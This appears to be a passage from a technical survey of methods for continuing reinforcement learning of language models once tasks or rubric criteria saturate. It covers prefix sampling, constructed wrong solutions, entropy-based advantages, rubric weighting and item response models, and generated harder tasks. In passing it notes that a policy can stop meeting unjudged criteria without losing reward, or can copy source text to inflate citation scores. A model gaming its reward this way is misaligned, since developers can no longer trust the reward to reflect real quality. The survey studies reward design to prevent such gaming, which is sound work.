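One training problem is to find how many of 50 students can score above the class average. The answer is 49, since one very low score can pull the average below all the others. Seven of eight rollouts got this right. The eighth assumed that at most half the class can be above average and answered 25. When the policy restarted from that false assumption, four rollouts rejected it and four repeated the error.

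Zhu and colleagues compared the method with a version of GRPO that already discards uniform groups. The table shows how long each took to reach roughly the baseline's best score, and the best score each achieved.

| Model and benchmark | Hours, baseline | Hours, prefix sampling | Best score, baseline | Best score, prefix sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 49.5 | 29.5 | 66.5% | 66.2% |
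| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 45.4 | 36.9 | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, SWE-bench Verified | 133.1 | 66.3 | 27.4% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 268.0 | 172.9 | 42.6% | 42.2% |

The main benefit is speed, since only the 14B model ended with a clearly better score. On 32 GPUs, that model needed about 2,100 GPU-hours instead of 4,300. Part of the saving on software tasks comes from replaying saved actions to recreate the code's state instead of having the policy generate them again.

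Nearly solved tasks seem to account for much of the speedup. The 4B model's training score peaked at step 211 with the baseline, at step 186 when prefix sampling helped only with hard tasks, and at step 110 when it also made easy tasks harder. Each result comes from a single run, and the mathematics pool excluded problems that the 4B model solved at least 75% of the time before training.

Pass rates also vary widely around the 50% average. In the 4B run, 26.8% of the restarted groups were still uniform, but less than 1% would have been if every group had a true pass rate of 50%. Some prefixes must make success almost impossible, while others do no harm. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each prefix, which takes extra rollouts.

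Prefix sampling does nothing for a group in which all eight attempts succeed. A task with a 97% pass rate has six or seven successes on only 21% of visits, so the method rarely applies to the tasks the policy has mastered best.

### Adding wrong answers on purpose

Yang and colleagues have the policy produce failures deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur. For each saturated task, they prompt it to solve the problem like a student with one subtle, plausible misconception, and to reach a wrong answer without mentioning the misconception. Each group of eight contains two such solutions and six ordinary ones. If all six ordinary solutions are correct, each gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong solution gets −1.73. The group size is unchanged, so training takes about the same number of rollouts.

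They compared this with changes at three other levels of training:

- **Data.** They added irrelevant information to the problem or rephrased it.
- **Reward.** They added half of a second score to the reward for correctness. It came from a reward model, or from a judge model that rated either the quality of the reasoning or how much a solution differed from the others.
- **Advantage.** They added imaginary rewards of zero when calculating the group's average, which gives every correct rollout a positive advantage. They call this zero-padding.

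All runs used the about 4,300 saturated MATH problems described earlier. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks of mathematics, general reasoning and instruction following.

| Level | Change | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Data | Irrelevant information | 28.1 | 39.3 |
| Data | Rephrasing | 27.4 | 37.4 |
| Rollout | Higher sampling temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
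| Rollout | Constructed wrong solutions | 31.5 | 41.2 |
| Reward | Reward model | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| Reward | Reasoning quality | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| Reward | Difference from other solutions | 28.0 | 35.1 |
| Advantage | Three imaginary zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |

Constructed wrong solutions gave the best average for both models. For the smaller model, the gain held across three random seeds (an average of 32.0, compared with 29.4 for GRPO). But the 4B model's average on the four mathematics benchmarks didn't improve, and nearly half of its total gain came from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Ordinary GRPO lowered the GPQA score from 38.9 to 31.3, while the constructed solutions raised it to 40.4, so much of the apparent gain came from avoiding that drop. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average improved by only 0.7 points over GRPO.

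Zero-padding helped the smaller model but hurt the larger one at every setting that Yang and colleagues tried. It pushes up the probability of every correct rollout with the same weight. If the policy always succeeds, those probabilities already sum to 1 and can't all rise, so the updates average to zero and leave only noise.

### Do artificial failures resemble real ones?

Yang and colleagues also compared three ways of making a wrong solution. In the first, they replaced only the final answer of a correct solution. In the second, they gave the policy the start of a solution and told it to continue to a chosen wrong answer. In the third, they had the policy write a complete wrong solution, as described above.

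| Wrong solutions | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer replaced | 27.7 | 33.4 |
| Continued to a chosen wrong answer | 30.3 | 37.3 |
| Written entirely by the policy | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Replacing the final answer performed worse than ordinary GRPO for both models, and it cut the 4B model's score on AIME 2025 from 27.4% to 4.0%. Because all tokens in a rollout share one advantage, the updates discouraged sound reasoning along with the wrong answer, so a failure is useful only if its reasoning is wrong.

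Even a coherent wrong solution may not contain a mistake the policy would make on its own. A policy that always multiplies correctly gains little from learning to avoid an invented multiplication error. Yang and colleagues compared artificial failures only with one another. Kim and colleagues used real failures, but with a different model, data and benchmarks, so we can't tell from their results whether real or artificial failures are more useful for training.

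Artificial failures have the clear advantage of remaining available once real ones are too rare to find. In one run, Yang and colleagues checked every ten steps for newly mastered problems and added them to the pool of saturated problems that received constructed wrong solutions. By step 80, the pool had grown by 443 problems, and accuracy on AIME 2025 had risen from 22.1% to 32.7%. They didn't report a matching run without the growing pool, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from reusing these problems.

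A model can also learn from solved problems when they are mixed with harder ones. When Yang and colleagues mixed saturated and unsaturated problems in different proportions, constructed wrong solutions raised the average by 1.8 to 3.1 points over GRPO, even when only 40% of the problems were saturated. Kim and colleagues, however, found that mixing the two kinds weakened the benefit.

### Sampling less likely tokens

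Constrained Uniform Top-K Sampling (CUTS), from *Too Correct to Learn* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), changes how the policy samples tokens. After the first five tokens of a response, CUTS takes the five most likely candidates for each next token, drops any with a probability below 3%, and picks among the rest with equal probability. If three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6% and 3%, ordinary sampling picks the first nine times in ten, while CUTS picks each a third of the time. If only one token meets the 3% threshold, CUTS always picks it.

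The full method, Mixed-CUTS, draws eight of the 16 rollouts in a group with ordinary sampling and eight with CUTS. If all the ordinary rollouts succeed but two of the CUTS rollouts fail, the group has mixed rewards and produces an update. When rewards are only 0 or 1, CUTS helps on solved tasks by causing these failures, because a group with 16 correct rollouts still gives no signal. This follows from Liang and colleagues' own variance formula, although they suggest that differences between correct solutions restore the signal.

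After training on MATH, Qwen3 4B scored 26.6% on AIME 2025 with GRPO and 41.7% with Mixed-CUTS, up from 21.5% before training. Qwen3 1.7B scored 22.8% with GRPO and 28.1% with Mixed-CUTS. But ordinary GRPO on a harder set of problems brought the 4B model to 54.1%, and adding CUTS raised this only to 56.0%. Where suitable harder problems exist, training on them can help far more than a better way of sampling easy ones.

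When Yang and colleagues retested Mixed-CUTS on fully saturated problems, it beat GRPO with the 1.7B model (30.9 to 28.9) but not with the 4B model (36.8 to 38.7). With the Llama model, it lowered the average score from 23.0 before training to 17.4. Response length may explain part of the disagreement with Liang and colleagues' results. Liang and colleagues allowed up to 12,000 tokens per response, and the average in their 4B run grew to more than 1,800, compared with about 1,200 under GRPO. Yang and colleagues allowed only 4,096, which may have cut off some of the longer solutions.

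A simpler option is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common everywhere. When Yang and colleagues raised it by a fixed amount, one model improved slightly and the other got worse. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes adjusting the temperature for each problem based on that problem's history, and reports better average and majority-vote results on mathematics benchmarks.

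### Giving uniform groups an advantage

RL-ZVP, described in *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), leaves the rollouts alone and replaces the zero advantages in uniform groups. It uses token entropy, a measure of how uncertain the policy was about the next token. In an all-correct group, a token's advantage is

A = αH

Here H is the entropy at that token and α is a small constant, usually 0.1. A token the policy was sure of gets almost no reinforcement, while one that starts a new line of reasoning may get a lot. When every response in a group is wrong, every advantage is negative or zero, and the most uncertain tokens get the smallest penalties.

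Le and colleagues tested RL-ZVP by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on MATH and an 8-billion-parameter model on a harder set of 17,000 problems. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was higher than with GRPO, by 2.8 points for the smaller model and 5.2 points for the larger one. RL-ZVP also beat dynamic sampling, which replaces uniform groups, even when dynamic sampling used three to five times as many rollouts.

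Most of this isn't evidence about solved tasks. The 8B model solved fewer than 5% of its problems at the start, so its early gains came mainly from all-wrong groups. A test with the smaller model separated the two kinds of group, using the average of three benchmarks:

| Uniform groups used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 46.8 |
| All-correct only | 47.8 |
| All-wrong only | 47.3 |
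| Both | 49.9 |
| Both, with advantages of +1 or −1 instead of entropy | 46.9 |

All-correct groups alone added about one point. The full gain also depends on α, since setting it to 0.05 gave no improvement over GRPO and setting it to 0.3 did worse.

Mathematically, we should expect little from these groups. A token's entropy depends on the text before it, not on which token the policy picks, so RL-ZVP gives every possible next token the same weight. Their probabilities can't all rise, so for a task the policy never fails, the updates nearly cancel out on average, as they do with zero-padding. If the policy sometimes fails, its successful rollouts contain more of the choices that lead to right answers, and RL-ZVP can reinforce those choices.

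Entropy also doesn't measure correctness, so *Beyond Entropy* (2026) replaces it with a token-level measure of disagreement meant to track whether a token is correct. Using only uniform groups, models trained with this measure scored 3.2% higher on average than models trained with RL-ZVP.

### Ranking correct answers

A training program can also reward something other than correctness. *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026) ranks a model's correct solutions to problems it solved in all eight attempts. One ranking comes from the model's own pairwise comparisons of its solutions, and another orders them by average entropy, lowest first. Hiss and colleagues then used methods other than GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to prefer the higher-ranked solutions.

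On long sums with many additions and subtractions, the starting model was right 10.6% of the time. Training it to imitate its own correct solutions raised this to 19.4%, and adding the entropy ranking raised it to 29.3%. When the training problems were easier than the test problems, accuracy was 14.6% with imitation alone and 22.4% with the ranking added. Even very easy sums therefore helped with harder ones, but much of the gain came from imitation alone.

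The results were worse on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The starting model scored 67.8%, and the table shows its accuracy after training with two methods. DPO compares only the best and worst solutions to each problem, while σ-RRHF uses the whole ranking and also imitates the best solution.

| Ranking by | DPO | σ-RRHF |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger judge model | 75.5% | 70.3% |
| Low entropy | 71.2% | 70.5% |
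| Chance | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| The model itself | 69.3% | 55.4% |

Hiss and colleagues found that the model's own rankings had a weak negative correlation with the stronger judge's (−0.2), while the entropy ranking had a moderate positive correlation with the judge's (0.56). Learning from a poor ranking lowered the model's accuracy by 12 points, even though every solution in the training data was correct. A second signal can therefore make a model less accurate even when it never favours a wrong answer over a right one.

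GRPO makes this risk greater on solved tasks. Suppose a judge scores seven correct solutions at 0.80 and the eighth at 0.81. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the gap were 0.5. In a group with both correct and incorrect solutions, this difference would hardly matter next to the reward for correctness. As the model solves more of the task pool, the judge's preferences therefore control more of the training.

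### Rewarding shorter answers

Length can be measured without a judge, and a shorter correct answer saves computation for everyone who uses the model. Responses grew longer under both Mixed-CUTS and RL-ZVP, and neither method rewards short answers, so the gains described so far didn't come from brevity.

When every answer in a group is correct, a length penalty on correct answers still distinguishes between them by giving shorter solutions higher rewards. Suppose a correct answer to the café problem earns 1 minus 0.2 for every 400 tokens, and a wrong answer earns 0. A correct solution then earns 0.8 at 400 tokens and 0.9 at 200. Any correct solution under 2,000 tokens still earns more than a wrong one, so the penalty doesn't seem to threaten accuracy.

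A length penalty can make training favour a less accurate policy. A policy that writes 400 tokens and succeeds 99% of the time has an average reward of 0.79, while one that writes 200 tokens and succeeds 95% of the time averages 0.86. The shorter policy would keep its advantage until its accuracy fell to 88%. The same calculation applies to other penalties, such as those on the number of times a model runs a program or searches the web.

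Developers could apply the length penalty only to groups in which every answer is correct, so that it disappears when short answers start to fail. With groups of eight, it would disappear slowly. At a pass rate of 95%, about two thirds of groups are still all correct and would keep pushing the policy toward shorter answers. With groups of 32, only about a fifth would.

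## What happens when all answers satisfy a rubric's criteria?

So far, a verifier has usually given each rollout a single verdict, right or wrong. Many requests, such as a question about a medicine or a brief for a film script, have no single right answer. For these, developers often use a rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a good answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. A judge model checks every answer against every criterion, and the answer's reward is usually the share of the available points it earns.

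Suppose a user asks how to store insulin, and the rubric has four criteria worth one point each. All eight answers in a group meet the first three, and seven also meet the fourth. Seven answers then earn a reward of 1 and one earns 0.75. The advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, as in the café example, and they would be the same if the fourth criterion were the whole rubric. A criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to every reward, so subtracting the group's mean removes it.

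A rubric's criteria can saturate one at a time, long before all answers in a group receive the same score. The update then depends entirely on the criteria where answers still differ, however minor those are. For example, if every answer satisfies three safety criteria and only some satisfy a fourth criterion on tone, the policy learns only about tone.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) reports that, across three models and four sets of questions, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every answer in a group. This count includes criteria that every answer failed, so mastery explains only part of it. In groups of eight, two answers earned equal points much less often, in 5.8% of pairs on medical questions and 20.6% on science questions.

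Saturation also builds during training. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write video scripts and counted the initial criteria on which all eight scripts had earned full marks at least once. The count rose faster later in training, even though the model saw each request only twice and each criterion could be counted only once.

### Weighting criteria by how well they split the group

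A simple response is to give more weight to the criteria that still separate answers. Yazdani and colleagues compared two such methods, DIVA and POW3R. DIVA replaces each criterion's points with the variance of its verdicts across the group of answers. A criterion that seven of eight answers meet then counts 44% as much as one that four of eight meet. POW3R keeps the points but multiplies them by a factor that rises with the standard deviation of the verdicts. It updates this factor gradually and limits how far it can move.

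Neither method recovers a signal from a criterion that all eight answers meet, because equal verdicts stay equal under any weight. The methods only change the balance among the other criteria. With DIVA, a trivial criterion that half the answers meet can outweigh a crucial one that a single answer fails. POW3R is less prone to this because it starts from the points the rubric's author chose.

### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

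Yazdani and colleagues' own method, Rubric Response Theory (RRT), replaces the sum of points with an item response model. Each criterion is an item with a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and each answer is a separate test-taker with a quality z, which plays the role of a person's ability θ. This helps with the problem, described earlier, that a single policy gives only one pass rate per task. A rubric gives several verdicts on each answer, so the answers can serve as a small population of test-takers.

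At each training step, RRT does the following:

1. A network predicts a and b for every criterion from the text of the question and the criterion. It consists of two small networks on top of a frozen model that turns text into numbers.
2. The policy writes eight answers, and a judge decides whether each one meets each criterion.
3. For each answer, the software finds the quality z that best explains its verdicts. It assumes that qualities follow a standard normal distribution before it takes the verdicts into account.
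4. GRPO uses z as the reward.
5. The software holds the z values fixed and adjusts the network by one small step, so that its predictions fit the new verdicts better. As the policy gets better at meeting a criterion, the predicted difficulty should fall.

The probability that an answer of quality z meets a criterion is

P = Φ(a(z − b))

Here the cumulative normal curve, Φ, replaces the logistic curve used earlier. With the logistic curve, the ranking of answers depends only on the total discrimination of the criteria they meet, so difficulty has no effect on it. But with the normal curve, meeting a hard criterion raises the estimated quality more than meeting an easy one, and failing a hard criterion lowers it less.

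Yazdani and colleagues prove that when criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of points measures quality best at every level, because the best weights depend on how good the answer is. The proof assumes that all criteria measure one shared quality and that verdicts are otherwise independent. In their data, the shared quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Verdicts on similarly worded criteria were more closely related than the model allows, so near-duplicate criteria are partly double-counted.

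### Two answers with equal points

Suppose the insulin rubric has only two criteria, each worth one point and with a discrimination of 1. The easy criterion (b = 0) requires an answer to say that unopened insulin belongs in the fridge. The hard one (b = 2) requires it to say that some long-acting kinds keep for up to 56 days at room temperature. One answer meets only the easy criterion, and another meets only the hard one.

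RRT finds the z that maximises the probability of each answer's verdicts, multiplied by the assumed distribution of qualities:

- Easy criterion only: Φ(z) × [1 − Φ(z − 2)] × e^(−z²/2)
- Hard criterion only: Φ(z − 2) × [1 − Φ(z)] × e^(−z²/2)

| Answer meets | Points | Quality, logistic curve | Quality, normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy criterion only | 1 of 2 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Hard criterion only | 1 of 2 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

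If these two answers formed a group, ordinary rubric rewards would be equal and provide no training signal. Under RRT, GRPO would assign an advantage of +1 to the answer with the 56-day detail and −1 to the other, even though their qualities differ by only 0.19.

A patient would probably prefer the answer that mentions the fridge. RRT's reward doesn't use the rubric's points, so it reflects how hard each criterion is but not how much it matters. Also, if the judge wrongly accepts an answer on a hard criterion, the model counts this as strong evidence that the answer is good. Some rankings are safe from these problems, because an answer that meets every criterion another answer meets, and at least one more, always gets a higher quality estimate.

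RRT can break ties only between answers with different patterns of verdicts. When all eight answers meet every criterion, it infers the same quality for all of them.

### A gain on one model out of three

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with each reward on four datasets of medical, scientific and general questions, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. The table shows the average share of rubric points the trained models earned on new questions.

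| Training reward | Points earned |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 70.0% |
| Sum of points (ordinary GRPO) | 73.8% |
| DIVA | 73.1% |
| POW3R | 74.7% |
| RRT, difficulty from observed pass rates | 73.8% and 73.9% |
| RRT, parameters predicted from text and then fixed | 75.2% |
| RRT, predictions updated during training | 75.5% |

RRT beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points, and the gap was the same whether answers were scored by points or by the number of criteria met. So leaving out the points assigned by the rubric's author did no visible harm on average. On medical and science questions, the gains were largest on criteria that the starting model often failed.

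On two other models, however, the method made almost no difference. The share of criteria met was 0.2 points lower than with GRPO for Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from a single training run, and the published confidence intervals cover variation between questions, not between runs, so a repeat on Qwen3.5-4B could give a noticeably smaller or larger gain.

The two versions that took difficulty from observed pass rates did no better than ordinary GRPO. They also fixed every discrimination at 1, so the full model's advantage could come from either predicting difficulty from text or letting discrimination vary. A separate test suggests that varying discrimination adds little. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the other verdicts on the same answer. The full model ranked a met criterion above an unmet one 79.5% of the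 time, compared with 79.4% when every discrimination was 1. The predicted difficulties were only moderately accurate, correlating with the observed ones at 0.38 to 0.48.

### Judging only the informative criteria

RRT can also save computation by skipping some of the judging, which is the slowest measured stage of these training steps. As in an adaptive test, the software can choose each criterion by its Fisher information, summed over all eight answers at their current estimated qualities. The judge checks the criterion with the highest total, and the software then updates the estimates. Criteria that nearly every answer is expected to meet come last, so the judge may never check them.

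| Criteria judged | Ordinary GRPO | RRT with fixed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73.8% | 75.2% |
| 80%, most informative | | 74.9% |
| Half, most informative | | 73.9% |
| Half, at random | 71.4% | 73.2% |

With only half the criteria judged, RRT scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them judged, but lost most of its advantage. Choosing the criteria by how informative they were, instead of at random, added 0.7 points. On medical and science questions, judging half the criteria halved the judging time and shortened each training step by 24% to 29%.

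Yazdani and colleagues found that the judge could skip 10% of criteria at random and still keep a correlation of 0.95 with the advantages from full judging. That share rose to 13% when they chose criteria by discrimination alone and to 21% when they chose by information, which also accounts for difficulty. Skipping criteria carries a risk, though, because a policy can stop meeting an unchecked criterion without losing any reward.

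### Replacing saturated criteria

Once all answers satisfy every criterion in a rubric, only new criteria can restore the reward signal. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai et al., 2026) adds new criteria while training an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a language model writes initial criteria for each question from search results, and these stay in the rubric throughout. At each step, GPT-4.1 compares the policy's reports and writes further criteria about their strengths and weaknesses. The software drops any of these later criteria on which all reports score the same, and from the rest it keeps those whose scores have the highest standard deviation.

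Training without the later criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened over time. The rule also drops criteria that every report fails, even though these may describe something the policy has yet to learn.

RARE avoids this by replacing only criteria on which all eight answers earn full marks. GPT-5.4 looks for remaining differences between the answers and writes at most three new criteria. The judge then scores the same eight answers again, so the new criteria affect the current update. In one case, every script contained all the elements the user had asked for, so the replacement criterion was whether the ending explains what came before. One script earned full marks because its reveal accounted for the earlier clues. Another earned zero because it explained a ghost as a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

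Tian and colleagues scored the trained models on twelve fixed measures of script quality. The table averages four training runs over three types of video.

| Rubric used in training | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 72.0 |
| DR Tulu's method, adapted to scripts | 70.4 |
| RARE, new criteria describe strengths | 74.0 |
| RARE, new criteria describe strengths or flaws | 74.6 |
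| RARE, new criteria describe flaws | 75.8 |

Criteria about flaws also separated the scripts most often, in 78% of replacements. DR Tulu's method did worse than a fixed rubric here, but it was designed for research reports, and its developers might have adapted it differently. On two other writing tasks, RARE's gains over fixed rubrics were small (8.34 versus 8.26 out of 10, and 4.26 versus 4.15 out of 5), with one training run each.

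Many of the replaced criteria had not saturated. At the end of the first pass through the data, Tian and colleagues revisited 940 replacements and sampled eight new scripts for each. All eight scripts fully met the old criteria in only 56% of groups, so the old criteria could have separated scripts in up to 44% of groups, compared with 53% for the new ones. Similarly, a pass-rate rule can retire a task too early after one lucky group. By the end of training, about one script in ten still fell short on the replaced criteria, and the reward no longer reflected this.

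Tian and colleagues also tested a different version of RARE, which periodically revises one rubric shared by all requests for a type of video. At the first revision, they split training into two branches from the same checkpoint, one with the old rubric and one with the revised rubric. The branch with the revised rubric led by an average of 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 after 20. This is good evidence that the revisions caused the improvement, because everything else was the same in both branches, including the order of the data. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of addressing saturation, because the revisions also make overly hard criteria easier to meet.

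### Criteria that separate answers for the wrong reason

A criterion can separate answers without measuring their quality. If half the answers about insulin contain a table, a criterion that requires a table has the highest possible spread, but it doesn't measure whether the advice is sound. Testers call an item valid when it measures what they want to measure, and separating answers isn't enough to establish that. The problem gets worse as training goes on, because the answers all come to satisfy the sound criteria, and the arbitrary ones then determine the update.

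Weighting criteria by spread makes the problem worse when verdicts are noisy. Yazdani and colleagues corrupted the verdicts on 30% of the criteria and compared the resulting advantages with those from clean verdicts. On medical questions, at a corruption level of 20%, the similarity between the two was 49.7% when they counted the criteria met, 44.1% with POW3R and 38.8% with DIVA. Both methods can give random verdicts extra weight because such verdicts split a group of answers well and neither formula includes a test of validity. A version of RRT that fits its parameters to each rubric's verdicts reached 55.7%. It estimates low discrimination for criteria with random verdicts, because those verdicts don't agree with the verdicts on other criteria.

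Agreement between criteria does not protect against an error they share. When the corrupted judge was too lenient toward longer answers on every criterion, RRT did worse than a simple count in all 19 comparisons. The item response model treats whatever the verdicts have in common as quality, so it treated length as part of quality.

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests validity more directly. Its policy writes both the answers and new criteria for judging them. A frozen copy of the starting model rejects criteria that are factually wrong, impossible to check, trivial or redundant, or that reward mere length or an irrelevant style. The policy earns a higher reward for criteria that pass this check, distinguish between the answers, and rank them similarly to other sets of proposed criteria. The software retires a criterion once every answer shows the desired behaviour.

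The table shows how an 8-billion-parameter model scored on two medical benchmarks, averaged over three runs.

| Version | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Full method | 45.1 | 53.8 |
| No reward for separating answers | 38.9 | 51.1 |
| No validity check | 43.1 | 47.8 |

Removing the reward for separating answers erased more than half of the model's gain on HealthBench. Without the validity check, the model scored lower on LLMEval-Med than it had before training.

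Three annotators with experience with medical rubrics also examined the stored criteria for 20 questions. The table shows the share they judged invalid after each pass through the training data.

| Version | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With validity check | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Without validity check | 12.1% | 24.2% | 33.1% | 39.1% |

Factual errors were the most common fault in both versions. The version without the check still rewarded agreement between sets of criteria, but this evidently didn't keep invalid criteria out. The share of invalid criteria could have risen over time because valid criteria are dropped once all answers satisfy them, while invalid ones stay, though Guan and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Even with the check, the share of invalid criteria grew almost fivefold, and the checking model agreed with the annotators only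 about 79% of the time.

DR Tulu's main safeguards are its permanent initial criteria and the search results used to write them. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, criteria written without search lowered the HealthBench score from 37.5 to 34.8, while criteria written from search results kept it about the same, at 37.9. GPT-4.1 can also write criteria against cheating, such as copying source text word for word to improve the citation score.

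RARE replaces only saturated criteria, which limits how much a bad replacement can change the reward. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, so the main results may reflect its own preferences. To check this, five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13.

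Guan and colleagues ran a similar blind test on 50 medical questions, comparing EvoRubric with a model trained with criteria from a separate, untrained generator. Annotators preferred EvoRubric's answer overall in 42% of cases and the other model's in 28%. EvoRubric's clearest advantages were in relevance and conciseness. The two models were almost level on factual accuracy, at 40% and 38%.

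## Where do harder tasks come from, and how is their difficulty measured?

Once a policy has mastered most of its task pool, even a good filter leaves few useful tasks. Developers get harder ones from programs that generate puzzles at an adjustable difficulty, from models that propose tasks, and from newly published problems. All three sources have improved models in experiments. Measuring the difficulty of new tasks is harder than getting them, because a pass rate depends on the policy as well as the task.

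### Programs that generate harder puzzles

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 400 puzzle environments that Zyphra later used for ZAYA1-8B. The difficulty level usually sets the problem's size. In the sorting environment, for example, the list grows by about 10% per level, from roughly 3 numbers at level 0 to 20 at level 20.

The software adjusts each environment separately:

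1. Training starts at level 0.
2. The software draws problems evenly from the current top level and up to three levels below it.
3. After rollouts on at least eight problems from the top level, it checks how many succeeded.
4. If at least 90% did, the top level goes up by one. Otherwise it stays where it is, and the count starts again.

Unlike Zyphra's rule, this one never lowers the level. It also favours fairly easy problems. Once four levels are in use, three quarters of the problems come from levels where the policy has already reached a 90% pass rate. At that rate, with rewards of 0 or 1, only about 57% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. Many of the environments give partial credit, which makes identical rewards within a group less common.

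Zeng and colleagues compared this rule with fixed difficulty ranges by training a 7-billion-parameter model on sorting and on multiplication. With levels 0 to 1, the share of mixed groups eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 100, some groups stayed mixed, but far fewer than under the adaptive rule. The adaptive rule did about as well as or better than a fixed range of 0 to 20, even though the test problems came from that range.

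They then trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 steps, the environments' top levels ranged from 0 to 12, and the adaptive rule consistently beat a fixed range of 0 to 20. The fixed range was a weak baseline, though, because more than a third of its levels were higher than any environment had reached.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on about 136,000 problems. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on the puzzles raised its average on six benchmarks by 3.37 points, compared with 0.49 points from 3,600 more GPU-hours on the old problems. New tasks can therefore restart progress when a model has exhausted its training pool, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from adaptive difficulty and how much from new material.

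### Tasks that a model proposes

Zeng and colleagues built their environments by hand because language models didn't reliably produce good ones. Single tasks are easier for a model to generate than whole environments. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses one 8-billion-parameter model both to write optimization problems and to solve them. To propose a problem, the model writes a story, the matching equations and a program that solves them. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, solves the equations to produce the reference answer. When solving, the model sees only the story and has to reconstruct the equations and the program.

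One early proposal is a problem about a company that makes products A and B, which earn $5 and $4 per unit. Each unit of A takes 2 units of raw material and 4 hours of labour, and each unit of B takes 3 units of material and 2 hours. The company has 120 units of material and 100 hours of labour. The maximum profit is $177.50, from 7.5 units of A and 35 of B, or $176 if the company can only make whole units. The verifier accepts answers within 1% of the reference, so it would accept either answer.

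The model then attempts each valid problem eight times, and the number of successes determines what happens to it:

| Successes out of 8 | Label | Treatment | Weight in solver training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Excluded | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | Hard | Kept | 50% |
| 3 to 6 | Medium | Kept | 30% |
| 7 | Easy | Kept | 20% |
| 8 | None | Excluded | 0% |

Over 15 rounds, 55.7% of valid proposals had no successes, 32.3% had between one and six, and 12.0% had seven or eight. Out of 100 valid proposals, the software would exclude at least 56 and keep between 32 and 44, before removing those that are too similar in structure. Each round trains the solver on 64 problems, about 51 new and 13 from a store of earlier ones. With the weights in the table, about 32 of the 64 are hard, 19 medium and 13 easy.

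Eight failures don't prove that a problem is unsolvable, so those excluded are probably a mix of hard problems and problems whose story doesn't match the equations.

We can't tell whether the proposals became harder for the model over time, because Jiang and colleagues combined the results of all 15 rounds. Their published examples grew from 2 variables and 4 constraints in the first round to 9 variables and 15 constraints in the fifth, but the example from the last round had 9 variables and 10 constraints.

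The table shows the share of 1,492 problems from six benchmarks that the model solved after training.

| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 68.4% |
| Full method | 90.3% |
| No proposer training | 84.3% |
| No store of earlier problems | 83.2% |
| No solver training | 79.8% |

The full method did about as well as a model trained on 50,000 prepared examples (90.4%), although that model was much better on one set of complex problems (77.5% versus 58.6%). Giving more weight to hard problems worked better than favouring easy or medium ones. The gains were smaller on industrial-scale problems, where a 31-billion-parameter model trained this way went from solving 8.9% of 213 problems to 11.7%, a gain of six problems.

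Measuring difficulty took little of the computation. Writing the problems and attempting each one eight times took 5.2 of the run's 73 hours.

### Rewarding the proposer for suitable difficulty

Jiang and colleagues reward the proposer for the structure of its problems, such as how many variables the constraints share. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-R0*, reward it directly for difficulty. Their generator writes a user's request, a menu of software tools and the correct tool call. A separate copy of the model attempts the task eight times, and the generator's difficulty reward depends on the number of successes:

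| Successes out of 8 | Difficulty reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 2 to 6 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.11 |

The generator gets no reward for tasks with no successes because they are likely to be ambiguous or impossible. It gets full reward across a wide range of success rates because estimates from eight attempts are noisy. The reward falls gradually on either side of that range, so the generator still gets useful feedback when a task lands outside it.

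Over three rounds, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five tool-use benchmarks rose from 24.9% to 47.8%. Training the same starting model on existing datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples gave averages between 43.6% and 46.1%. Without the difficulty reward, the average was 43.5%. With a generator that was never trained, it was 41.7%, so nearly three quarters of the gain required no generator training. The small model may have mostly needed practice at calling tools, regardless of task difficulty.

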